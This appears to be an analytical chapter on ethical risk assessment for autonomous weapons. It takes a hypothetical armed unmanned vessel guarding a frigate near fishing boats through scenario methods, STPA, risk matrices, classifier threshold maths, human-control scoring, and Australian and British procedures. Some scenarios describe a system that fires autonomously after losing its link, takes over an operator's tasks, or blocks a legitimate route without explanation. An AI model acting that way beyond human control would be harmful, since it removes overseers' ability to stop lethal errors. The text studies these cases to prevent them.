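A frigate lies off a coast where people fish. An armed unmanned vessel patrols between the frigate and the shore, with a radar, a thermal camera, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. An officer in the frigate's operations room watches the camera picture and can order the vessel to fire. The captain has drawn two circles around the frigate, one at four nautical miles and one at one nautical mile. The unmanned vessel hails any boat that enters the outer circle, and the captain doesn't want an unidentified boat to enter the inner one. A fishing boat doing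 6 knots takes 30 minutes to get from the outer circle to the inner one, and an attack craft doing 30 knots takes 6 minutes.

In the expected course, forty boats leave the harbour before dawn, and all but one pass outside the outer circle. The vessel hails the one that takes a short cut, the skipper turns away and nobody fires. Even this course includes a decision point, because the circle covers good fishing grounds. When the captain chose its size several days earlier, he or she put the crew's safety ahead of the fishermen's income.

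**Lost radio link.** The vessel is hailing a boat two miles from the frigate when its link fails. The boat keeps coming at 6 knots and will reach the inner circle in ten minutes. The officer can't see the camera picture or give orders, so the vessel will follow its preset instructions. Opening fire may protect the frigate if an enemy has jammed the link, but it may kill fishermen needlessly if an aerial has broken. The frigate still has its own lookouts and guns, which makes holding fire less dangerous. The captain has to decide before the vessel leaves whether it should fire if the link fails.

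**Boats converging.** Twelve boats cross the outer circle together and head for the frigate, and none answers the radio. At the walkthrough, a naval officer takes this for a swarm attack. A woman from the fishing cooperative says that boats turn together when a shoal moves, and that skippers switch off their radios to keep a good spot secret. Turning together and radio silence are therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than the officer assumed. The watch officer has 30 minutes for twelve boats, or two and a half minutes each, and will probably start with the boat at the top of the screen. So the group also has to list the earlier decision about how the software ranks the boats.

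**A boat in distress.** A boat with a dead radio is taking on water and heads for the frigate, the nearest help. On a thermal camera, two men emptying buckets over the side may look like two men laying mines. Even if the officer sees signs of an emergency, they could be faked. The captain can risk the frigate by letting the boat approach, or risk a launch crew by sending them to meet it. Waiting for more certainty protects both crews, but the boat may sink.

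Four boats are fishing two miles from the frigate, and one of them is an enemy in disguise. It cuts its nets and accelerates to 30 knots, so it will reach the inner circle in two minutes and the frigate in four. The other three boats are behind it in the line of fire. The officer can order the vessel to fire immediately or to move to a safer angle first. Moving takes a minute, and an attacker who understands the navy's rules will plan to use that delay.

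The military participants want to end the last scenario when the vessel fires. The woman from the cooperative asks who picks up the survivors, since the vessel has no crew to pull anyone out of the water. A boat from the frigate could pick them up, but it might meet a second attacker, so the group adds another decision point.

| Decision point | Values in tension | Who decides, and with what information | Time available |
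| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How large to make the outer circle | Crew's safety; fishermen's income | Captain, with a chart of the fishing grounds | Days, before the mission |
| What the vessel does without a link | Crew's safety; fishermen's lives | Captain, without knowing which boat it will concern | Days, before the mission |
| How the software ranks boats | Crew's safety; fishermen's safety | Captain and designers, with knowledge of local fishing habits | Weeks, before the mission |
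| Whether to fire on a converging boat | Crew's safety; fishermen's lives | Watch officer, with the camera picture and radar track | 2.5 minutes per boat |
| Whether to admit, meet or hold off a boat in distress | Lives of those aboard; safety of the frigate and launch crews | Captain, with the camera picture and the officer's report | 10 minutes from a distance of two miles, less if it is sinking fast |
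| When to fire on the accelerating boat | Crew's safety; lives of nearby fishermen | Watch officer, with the positions of all four boats | 2 minutes |
| Whether to send a launch for survivors | Survivors' lives; launch crew's safety | Captain, with the radar picture of the remaining boats | Minutes in cold water, longer in warm |

### Situations nobody imagined

The method's main weakness is that a scenario contains only what its authors imagined. In the example, nobody thought of children who row out to the vessel on a dare. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* warns that analysts, designers and workers can't predict many events in operations like these.

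People also overlook events that they could have predicted. Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, describe how development teams look for confirmation of ideas they like and reinforce one another's opinions. The paper reviews 40 methods for foreseeing the harmful effects of technology, all of which guard against one-sidedness, at least by involving people with different backgrounds. In 29, participants deliberately consider opposing views, and in 28 they step back from their usual ways of thinking. Diefenbach and colleagues advise combining these techniques, but they compared the methods without testing which finds more problems.

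*Varied participants* have the most direct evidence behind them, though it comes from civilian technology. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) analysed 119 stories that consumers, content creators and technology developers wrote about generative AI and the news. Only consumers raised mental harm, and only developers raised loss of control. However, respondents had to choose a main character from their own group, which would have produced some differences anyway. With only 35 to 43 stories per group, a rare theme could also be missing from one group by chance. Friedman and colleagues report a more telling case, in which researchers asked homeless young people how a mobile phone could keep them safe. One young man wrote that he would record police officers who harassed him. A design team that thought of safety as protection from criminals could easily have missed this use.

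Armed forces will find it harder to recruit such participants. Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that they still need experience involving citizens from a mission area. If the people affected can't attend, Friedman and colleagues would accept advocates, but an advocate in a distant capital may not know why skippers switch off their radios. Boshuijzen-van Burken sees secrecy as another threat, since weapons design is often classified. The navy could show the fishermen a version of the scenario with false distances and sensor ranges, because it needs only their knowledge of fishing.

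Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that if a team decides early on that a piece of software doesn't count as autonomous, the team may stop consulting the people who would use the software.

*Adversarial scenario writers* try to make the system fail. Diefenbach and colleagues' methods include "adversary personas", in which developers imagine people who might attack or abuse a product. For the guard vessel, a writer could search the firing rules for ways an adversary could make it kill fishermen, such as paying a skipper to race towards the frigate with a parcel. Diefenbach and colleagues also think deliberately bleak scenarios may counteract optimism. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment in which adversarial writers found more moral problems than ordinary writers did.

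The closest evidence comes from *Farsight* (2024), which tested software that shows developers of AI applications possible uses, affected groups and harms generated by AI. The software's users anticipated significantly more harms than people using existing resources, and the harms were of similar quality. Many also thought of new harms by connecting the suggestions. A language model could help a naval team in the same way, although it may know little about fishing off a particular coast.

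*Systematic variation* relies less on inspiration. Analysts list the relevant factors and combine their settings. For the guard vessel, the factors might be day or night, link working or lost, one boat or many, slow or fast, and radio answered or silent. Five factors with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 scenarios, which would take a group more than five hours to review at ten minutes each.

Some combinations of factors may make no sense. To filter these out, Wildt and Schweizer use cross-impact balances, in which analysts judge how each factor promotes or hinders the others and keep the combinations that are consistent. They tested the technique on voice assistants and gene drives and found it helpful for building scenarios in which people's values change over time. In the frigate's case, for example, fishermen who accept the outer circle in the first month may resent it by the sixth.

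A computer can run through many more variants than a group of people can. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a design in which a simulated autonomous weapon meets many situations drawn from two sets, one more ethically complex than the other. But someone has to define both sets, and varying the listed factors doesn't add missing ones. If nobody in the group knows the habits of local skippers, the group will treat silence as a sign of hostility in all 16 scenarios with a silent radio.

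Analysts could stop when a new group of participants adds no new decision points, but this would show only that these participants have run out of ideas. Situations that none of them foresaw could still arise at sea. Friedman and colleagues observe that unexpected values and tensions often emerge after people start using a system, and Heijnen and colleagues hold that no set of methods can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation. The frigate's officers should therefore keep adding scenarios once the vessel is at sea, starting with any incident in which it nearly fired on a boat by mistake.

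## Hazard analysis and risk scores

Safety engineers also need to find situations that nobody has thought of. To do this, they ask the same short list of questions about every part or command of a system and write down what could go wrong. Engineers developed these methods for physical harm, but an analyst can use them for moral harm by widening the list of things worth protecting. Many engineers then score each hazard to decide which to deal with first, but scoring is harder to adapt to moral harm than the search for hazards.

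### Guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, dates from the 1970s and is common in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. A team takes each parameter of a process, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "reverse flow", the team asks what could push the liquid back and what it would then reach. According to *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), the results depend greatly on the team's skill, and the number of combinations can become unmanageable.

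To look for moral harm in this way, a team needs a broader idea of a hazard. The British Standards Institution provided one for robots in BS 8611, first published as *Guide to the ethical design and application of robots and robotic systems* (2016). In the current edition, *BS 8611:2023* (2023), ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. It describes such hazards for industrial, care, service and medical robots and gives guidance on reducing them.

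Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, combined the two approaches. Their seven guide words are "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never", and each describes a departure from what the user expects. They tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot, assuming that one of its functions was to offer to set up a video call when its user looks lonely. For "more", they imagined that Ari wrongly concludes its user is lonely, and that the user trusts the robot enough to doubt their own feelings. For "opposite", they noted that many cultures value periods of seclusion.

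The group recorded 21 hazards, two of which were not in BS 8611. This shows that guide words can produce ideas, but the five participants were the researchers themselves, and they didn't test whether the method produces more ideas than an ordinary discussion would.

An analyst of the armed vessel would need to consider what both its users and the people it meets expect. For example, the vessel hails boats that come close. Under "late", the analyst might consider a skipper who hears the hail only when it is too late to turn. Under "opposite", the analyst might consider a skipper who is frightened by the loudspeaker and speeds up, which the classifier may count as a sign of attack.

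### One command: open fire

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) concentrates on commands. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical instructions for it. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can find dangers in a system where nothing is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a loss. For the vessel that guards the frigate, the four steps might go as follows:

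1. *Losses and hazards.* The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as the deaths of sailors or fishermen. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses, such as the gun firing on a civilian boat. Turning a hazard round gives a constraint: the gun must not fire on a civilian boat.
2. *Control structure.* They draw who controls what. The watch officer sends commands to the vessel and receives a camera picture and a radar track in return.
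3. *Unsafe control actions.* They ask how each command could cause a hazard.
4. *Loss scenarios.* They work out why someone might give the command in those circumstances.

For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the order to open fire, they produce these cases:

| The order to fire | Example | Who may suffer |
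| --- | --- | --- |
| Comes when it shouldn't | The boat is a fishing boat with a dead radio | Fishermen |
| Doesn't come when it should | The officer is still checking another boat when an attacker closes in | Sailors |
| Comes too early or too late | The skipper has had no time to answer the hail, or the attacker has moved in front of other boats | Fishermen, and sailors if the officer waits |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The gun keeps firing after the crew has surrendered, or stops while the attacker can still reach the frigate | The surrendered crew, or sailors |

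In the scenario walkthrough, the participants thought about when to start firing and whom to rescue afterwards, but their decision points did not include the surrendering crew. The prompt about duration makes the crew hard to overlook.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the resulting hazard. One entry for the vessel might read: "The watch officer gives the order to fire while the surrendered crew has its hands up, so the gun fires on people who are no longer fighting." In the fourth step, the analysts might find that smoke hides the crew from the thermal camera, or that the order releases a ten-second burst that the officer can't interrupt. The camera, gun and officer would all have performed as intended. The designers could shorten the burst and require a new order for each one.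 They could then repeat the analysis, because shorter bursts give an attacker more time.

The method can only protect against losses that the analysts list. The handbook's examples, which Eclipse reproduces online, include loss of life, damage to vehicles and loss of a mission, such as a defence mission. *E-LENS* (2025) adds the loss of fairness. A naval team could add the loss of the fishermen's income, which would make the size of the zone around the frigate a hazard. STPA also takes a lot of expert labour, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that engineers mainly use it for severe losses such as deaths. A team with little time is therefore likely to drop the less dramatic moral harms first.

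### From values to requirements

IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, starts with values instead of commands. It sets out processes for tracing values from a system's first concept to its design. The standard is also published as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022). Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler describe how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022).

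The project team and representatives of those affected answer three questions. What good or harm would the system do if people used it widely? How would it affect their character in the long term? Which principles does the team consider too important to lose? In three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students who assessed the platform of a telemedicine company in Vienna identified 54 possible violations of values and 63 values that the platform could promote.

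Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting with a ready-made list. Students who had read a list that included privacy named it as the main issue for an app that tracks elderly customers in a clothes shop. Other students talked to customers at the shop and found that the customers cared most about getting help. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because only the second group met the customers.

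The team then ranks the values and turns them into *ethical value requirements*, preferably with testable thresholds. For the armed vessel, the requirement might be that every skipper has three minutes and two ways to answer before anyone may fire. This would lead to technical requirements, such as a loudspeaker and a signal lamp, and to organisational ones, such as someone on duty who speaks the local language.

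The ranking is less useful when two values conflict. Spiekermann and Winkler don't want teams to treat core values as trade-offs, so they rank them by importance. But whether fishermen's lives rank above sailors' lives or below them, an engineer can't work out from the ranking how certain the classifier must be before it raises an alarm.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Suppose the vessel meets 200 boats, of which 5 are hostile. Its classifier catches 95% of hostile boats and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On average, it raises

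5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alarms and 195 × 0.02 = 3.9 false alarms.

Of these 8.65 alarms, 3.9 (about 45%) are for civilian boats. The share is this high because there are 39 civilian boats for every hostile one, so the classifier raises many false alarms even though it wrongly flags only one civilian boat in fifty. An officer who knows only that error rate might expect almost every alarm to be genuine. If only one of the 200 boats were hostile, about 81% of the alarms would be false.

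The engineers can change these figures by adjusting the confidence threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm. The strict and loose settings below are invented.

| Setting | Hostile boats caught | Civilian boats flagged | Hostile boats missed | Civilian share of alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 80% | 0.5% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 0.25 of 5 | 45% |
| Loose | 99% | 6% | 0.05 of 5 | 70% |

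Moving from the strict to the middle setting catches 0.75 more hostile boats and flags about 2.9 more civilian ones, or roughly 4 civilian boats for each extra hostile boat caught. Moving from the middle to the loose setting catches only 0.2 more hostile boats and flags 7.8 more civilian ones, a ratio of 39 to 1. If the vessel fires on every alarm, the loose setting is safest for the sailors and the strict setting is safest for the fishermen.

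A little algebra shows what value judgement a setting contains. Let p be the probability that a boat is hostile, M the harm of missing an attacker and F the harm of firing on a civilian boat. Firing causes less expected harm than holding fire if

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

A 10% threshold for firing makes sense only if missing an attacker is nine times as bad as firing on a fishing boat. A 50% threshold treats the two errors as equally bad. An engineer who picks 10% because it worked well in trials may never have considered this ratio, but it will still be built into the vessel's firing decisions. Choosing the threshold is a moral decision, and someone with the authority to put sailors or fishermen at risk should make it.

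### Inherent and residual risk

Engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In a common scoring method, they rate both from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. They may score both the *inherent risk*, before any safeguards, and the *residual risk*, which remains when the planned safeguards are in place and working.

For example, if the vessel fired on every alarm at the middle setting, it would attack 3.9 civilian boats for every 200 contacts. If an officer checks each alarm and recognises nine civilian boats in ten, but mistakes one attacker in twenty for a civilian, the number of civilian boats attacked falls to 0.39. The number of missed attackers rises from 0.25 to about 0.49, because the officer wrongly clears some that the classifier had caught. The safeguard therefore greatly reduces the risk to fishermen but almost doubles the risk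 to sailors. It works only while the officer has a radio link. If the link fails and the vessel is set to fire on its own, the fishermen face the inherent risk again.

*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) uses "inherent risk" differently, to mean risk that engineers can treat but never eliminate, an idea taken from research on self-driving cars. Inherent risk in this sense remains after safeguards are in place, so anyone comparing two risk assessments needs to check which meaning each one uses.

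Braun and colleagues also argue that civilian safety engineering doesn't fit weapons, because some of the harm is intentional. They separate three kinds of risk:

- *Unintended harm from the system*, such as debris that falls on a town after an air-defence missile hits its target. Engineers should reduce this as they would in a civilian system.
- *Intended harm from the system*, such as the destruction of the attacking aircraft. Military decisions and the laws of war govern this.
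- *Harm from the external threat*, such as the damage the aircraft would have done. A weapon may reduce this risk, but it can also become a target or encourage escalation.

Braun and colleagues want decision-makers to weigh all three risks and to compare deploying a weapon with not deploying it. This usefully corrects an analysis that counts only the weapon's accidents. However, the third risk depends on what an enemy will do, and they concede that it is extremely hard to calculate. The first two are also hard to separate when the target's identity is uncertain. If the vessel fires on an alarm at the middle setting, there is a 55% chance that the harm is the kind its commander intended.

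Under the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, the authority that buys a system has to accept its residual risk. Braun and colleagues point out that the people who decide may not be the ones at risk. In this case, a naval procurement office would accept a risk on behalf of fishermen.

### Sorting weapons into risk levels

Ravi Panwar avoids multiplication altogether in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a 2024 volume edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen. Panwar describes each weapon by five parameters: whether it is a single platform, a network or a swarm; how autonomous it is; what it targets; whether it is purely defensive; and whether it is nuclear. The possible values give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, which Panwar reduces to ten classes of weapon. Two classes of decision support system bring the total to twelve, spread over five levels:

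- *Unacceptable*: fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, seek out people or keep learning during operations.
- *High*: most other fully autonomous weapons, as well as armed swarms and semi-autonomous nuclear weapons.
- *Medium*: the remaining weapons, including purely defensive ones.
- *Trust requirements*: decision support systems for critical tasks, such as suggesting attack options.
- *Negligible*: other support systems, for example in logistics.

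The armed vessel would be at the medium level while an officer orders each shot. It would move to the high level if it could fire by itself after losing its link. Having an officer watch and intervene if needed would not lower the level, because Panwar doubts that such supervision works in fast combat and treats it as full autonomy. Panwar also warns that outsiders may be unable to tell which mode a weapon is in, since a software change can switch it.

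Panwar applied the scheme to more than 25 existing systems and seven notional or generic ones. This showed that the classes are usable, but not that weapons at higher levels do more harm. The scheme also has no parameter for the surroundings, so a vessel in an empty sea would have the same risk level as one among forty fishing boats, although the danger to civilians is very different. The scheme is better suited to deciding how strictly to review a weapon than to finding the moral problems of a particular mission.

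### What a risk score hides

Ratings from 1 to 5 put hazards in order but don't show how far apart they are, so multiplying severity by likelihood can give absurd results. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A severity of 3 means one death and a severity of 5 means a hundred, while a likelihood of 1 means one chance in 10,000 per patrol and a likelihood of 2 means one in 1,000. A hazard with severity 3 and likelihood 2 then scores 6, and a hazard with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores only 5, even though its expected deaths per patrol are ten times higher.

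| Hazard | Severity × likelihood | Expected deaths per patrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sinking a crowded ferry | 5 × 1 = 5 | 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 |
| Killing a lone fisherman | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001 |

The ferry causes ten times as many expected deaths but gets the lower score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this kind of reversal among 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that rankings can be worse than random when the rarest events do the most damage. The rarest disasters at sea are often the most damaging.

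The result also depends on the unit of exposure. The illustrative matrix in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, rates a "serious" harm with a probability below 20% as a negligible risk. The vessel has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a given civilian boat. If it fires on every alarm and the harm counts as serious, the risk per boat is negligible. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one across 195 civilian boats is 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁵, or about 98%, which the matrix rates as an extreme risk.

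A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose one setting leads to an expected 1.0 deaths among sailors and 0.2 among fishermen over a deployment, and another leads to 0.2 among sailors and 1.0 among fishermen. Both get the same score of 1.2. The second conflicts with Walzer and Margalit's view of the soldiers at the apartment building, a principle that Blanchard and colleagues call *due care*, but an analyst who adds the two groups' deaths together ignores that principle.

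Researchers on automated vehicles use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where a good overall balance hides unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. Braun and colleagues think their balance avoids this, since it compares benefit and collateral damage within one scenario. That isn't enough to make the distribution of risk fair, because the sailors and the fishermen are in the same scenario, and one group can still bear risk for the other's safety.

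Finally, an average doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose ten vessels each meet a type of civilian boat that their classifiers get wrong 2% of the time. The expected number of errors is 0.2 whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all ten vessels fail at once is practically zero. But if the vessels run identical software and the error comes from, say, the weather that night, there could be a 2% chance that all ten fire on civilians. Ten human officers can share a mistaken belief too, but they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

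### Scoring human control

Some researchers score human control itself. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, rate five aspects of control from 0 to 1 and add them with these weights:

score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit.

Nayak and colleagues give the greatest weight to override, the ability to stop the weapon in operation, and call this a "design choice". For a target with an 85% probability of being civilian, they set the pass mark at 0.875. A system that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on everything else gets 0.88 overall and passes. They point this out and therefore also require a minimum score on each aspect.

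The framework concerns cyber weapons, but its scoring can also be applied to the armed vessel. A weapon scores 0.5 on override if its stop command depends on a channel that may fail, such as the vessel's radio link. With perfect scores on everything else, the vessel would get 0.85 and fail. If the weight of override fell to 0.15 and the other weights rose in proportion, the vessel would score 0.925. The pass mark, which also depends on the weight of override, would be about 0.863, so the vessel would pass. The same vessel goes from failing to passing when the weight of override drops below about 0.26.

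Nayak and colleagues scored 11 past cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, all well below the pass mark. This result doesn't depend on how the five aspects are weighted, since every operation fell short on each of them. The only case they passed was an imaginary defensive system, which they scored at 0.91. When three separate instances of a language model applied the same criteria, they scored that system between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed. The score can identify very poor control, but it is unreliable near the pass mark, where a navy would most want to use it.

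### The case for scores

Defenders of scoring reply that armed forces can't deal with every hazard at once, and that explicit criteria help an organisation set priorities and distribute money. Blanchard and colleagues accept many of the criticisms of risk matrices but consider them effective for choosing safeguards if analysts refine them carefully. To limit subjectivity, they propose that analysts record the strength of the evidence for each probability. A low probability based on weak evidence could then count as much as a higher one based on strong evidence.

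Scores also have the advantage that other people can check them. Nayak and colleagues published their weights and ratings, so a critic can calculate the values at which a verdict changes. Their own test with independent raters showed that the passing case was weak. A committee that merely declared a weapon "acceptable" would be harder to challenge. Britain's defence ministry also rates ethical risks, which at least leaves a record that someone can dispute.

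These are good reasons to write numbers down, but they don't justify combining them into one total. Blanchard and colleagues are cautious about this themselves. They propose weighing a principle, such as protecting civilians, against the benefit of a weapon with a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (interference with the principle × importance of the principle) / (benefit of the weapon × importance of the benefit).

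The higher the result, the stronger the case for protecting the principle. But the paper doesn't insert any values, partly because people could regard them as arbitrary.

A navy could use scores to rank similar hazards that threaten the same people, such as the different ways the vessel might hit a fishing boat. For choices that move risk from one group to another, it would do better to keep separate estimates for sailors and fishermen, give the worst case alongside the average, and record who chose the alarm threshold and why. The estimates would still need error rates measured in trials with the boats, weather and crews that the vessel will encounter.

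## Ethical risk assessments in defence ministries

Once analysts have found the situations in which a weapon might do moral harm, someone with authority has to decide whether to accept the risk. Some defence ministries have a procedure for this, which Britain calls an AI ethical risk assessment. A project team checks its system against a list of questions or principles and records the problems and the planned safeguards. In Britain the team also rates the system, and the rating determines how senior the approver must be.

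### The Australian method

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) grew out of a single workshop held by the Australian air force, a research centre for autonomous systems and the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the defence department's research arm. It is a resource for people who manage AI projects and does not represent the views of the Australian government. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, describe its five *facets*, which contain 20 topics between them:

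| Facet | Question | Topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Education; command |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Effectiveness; integration; transparency; human factors; scope; confidence; resilience |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Sovereign capability; safety; supply chain; test and evaluation; misuse and risks; authority pathway; data subjects |
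| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender; de-escalation |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Explainability; accountability |

An authority pathway is software that takes an operator through required steps before an action such as firing a weapon. Data subjects are the people whose data a system uses. For the vessel that guards the frigate, an analyst considering the topic of surrender would identify the crew with its hands up. The fishermen's lost income is harder to place under any of the 20 topics.

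The method has three tools. A team uses the checklist to describe the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators, what protects it from misuse, and which frameworks apply. The team must also bring in subject experts and test the system. The risk matrix records each ethical risk and its planned treatment. The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is a formal document that contractors write for projects with higher ethical risk.

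### The first formal application

Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment to DSTG from the prime minister's department, was the first to apply the method formally. The work ran from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021 with one full-time analyst, although only about eight weeks were available according to an appendix.

The subject was an imagined command system modelled on Allied IMPACT, which Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had built for research. In a 2018 exercise, Allied IMPACT let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. That would usually take about 68 people, or about four per vehicle. The operator chooses a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. One module checks plans against policies such as airspace rules, and another takes the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released.

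Nobody intended to deploy Allied IMPACT, so Gaetjens and colleagues considered what might go wrong if a more developed version went into service. They assumed this version would have a feature that DSTG was still developing, which tracks the operator's voice and eyes for signs of overload. When the operator is overloaded, the system shows less information and takes over more tasks.

Gaetjens read the technical documents and the operators' training manual, interviewed six specialists and watched a two-day demonstration. The next step was to examine the system under each of the 20 topics and sort the difficulties that operators had reported in 2018 by facet. The team then wrote a scenario about each risk that looked significant. They had expected the scenarios to show which topics mattered, but found issues that each involved several topics. They therefore returned to the full list, found more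 risks and used them to revise the scenarios.

Gaetjens and colleagues concluded that the method was "comprehensive and effective". However, all six specialists were DSTG staff, two of them co-wrote the case study, and one of those two, Kate Devitt, was also the lead author of the method. The study used only parts of the checklist and did not try the risk matrix or the assurance plan. It shows that one analyst with a few months and helpful colleagues can use the topics to find problems, but a project team with only a few hours might not get as far.

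### Seven scenarios

The scenarios take place in invented countries or in ordinary training:

- *Conflicting information.* A drone sees suspicious activity in a building, and a ground robot finds toys and children's books inside. The system classifies the occupants as probably children, without giving a level of confidence. Soldiers outside think they are enemy fighters but aren't sure. The commander trusts the system and uses tear gas to clear the building. The occupants turn out to be fighters, who attack the soldiers and cause casualties.
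- *Transfer of control.* Dragonia lends a drone to its ally Aldova during a joint mission. When the mission crosses a border, the drone's own rules of engagement forbid it to follow. The operator has to break the rules or leave the troops below without protection.
- *Overriding the system.* An operator finds a faster route for an urgent flight and clears it with air traffic control, because it briefly enters civilian airspace. The policy module blocks the route without explanation, and the drone arrives after the mission is over.
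- *Attack.* A cyberattack disables the system while one operator is managing 30 vehicles, a job for about 120 people. The operator hasn't practised manual control for months, and the engineers lack critical information about components that allies built.
- *Flawed data.* Developers trained the voice analysis mostly on white men who are native English speakers. For years it underrates how well women, ethnic minorities and people with another first language cope with a heavy workload. They rarely become operators, and some of them sue.
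- *Different outcomes.* A tired operator is slow to respond, so the system starts to assign vehicles by itself. It can't reassign the ones the operator has already sent on minor tasks, and its choices get steadily worse. An alert operator in the same exercise keeps control and does much better.
- *Promotion.* An operator has nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, which the eye tracker records as inattention. A colleague gets the promotion.

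In the *Different outcomes* scenario, routine choices of vehicle together caused missions to fail, although no one would have asked for a human decision on any of them. A list of decision points can miss this combined effect. An analyst who considers only whether each decision affects human values could leave all of them to the machine.

The seven scenarios cover harm to outsiders less well. None ends with an injured civilian, and the last three are about how armed forces assess or treat their own operators. The first could easily have ended with the robot finding no toys and classifying a family as fighters. DSTG staff supplied all the expertise, so it isn't surprising that they thought mainly of DSTG's users. The team also had no time to test the scenarios on the personnel they were meant for.

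### When a less accurate algorithm may be better

In the case study, Gaetjens and colleagues suggest to developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the most helpful to the person making the decision. A less efficient one might be better if it works in a way that fits how people ought to make the decision.

Suppose the frigate's navy can choose between two classifiers. One labels 97 of every 100 boats correctly but shows only the label, so the officer has nothing to check and accepts it. The other labels 94 correctly and lists its reasons, such as radio silence or a sudden turn. If the officer recognises four of its six errors and overrules none of its correct labels, two errors remain, compared with three for the more accurate classifier. These figures are invented, and the result would reverse if the officer caught only two errors. Gaetjens and colleagues didn't test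 this trade-off, but they call for research into what information people need to make good judgements and how to convey it quickly.

They also warn that a short menu of plays may prevent an operator from doing something better, and ask whether it is then fair to hold the operator responsible. They point out that even close allies don't fully disclose how their components work, so it may be impossible to test the integrated system exhaustively.

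For Australia's defence department as a whole, the study recommends a framework for accountability, better training and a policy on data. The executive summary calls these "critical policy gaps", but the main text says the project lacked the resources to examine the department's policies thoroughly, so the department might already have such policies. The study gives good reasons to have them but doesn't establish that the department lacked them.

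Gaetjens and colleagues also found faults in the method. It uses "accountability" mainly to mean keeping records, rather than deciding who answers for an outcome. They suggest adding topics for data, interfaces and ways to contest a decision. To save time, they propose that a team first rate each topic from 1 to 3 for the system being assessed, then concentrate on the topics rated 3.

### Britain's directive

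British staff have less choice about whether to make an assessment. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, from targeting software to personnel systems, but not to low-risk office tools. The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to follow as far as they can.

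A team must assess the ethical risks at the outset of a project and again whenever a material change to its scope or outputs affects the overall risk. It works from five principles:

- *Human-centricity*: assess the effects on everyone the system touches, good and bad.
- *Responsibility*: make clear who answers for the system and how people control it.
- *Understanding*: ensure that the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough.
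- *Bias and harm mitigation*: act in advance against unexpected or unintended harm.
- *Reliability*: demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Under human-centricity, the team must identify everyone affected, including civilians and the targets of attacks. It should consider their physical safety, political freedom, economic security, culture, health, food, environment and access to information. The fishermen's lost income therefore belongs in a British assessment. The team must also analyse each of a system's modes, so it must assess the guard vessel both with and without a working radio link.

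Another provision requires projects to involve "users" in developing and testing a system, and a footnote defines users to include people affected by it. Read literally, this means the navy would have to involve the fishermen, which may be more than the drafters intended.

The team then gives the system a rating that combines impact and likelihood. The objections to multiplying such scores apply here if a team multiplies them, but the more distinctive feature is what the rating does:

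| Rating | Who approves |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a very senior official, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the navy, which may delegate the decision |

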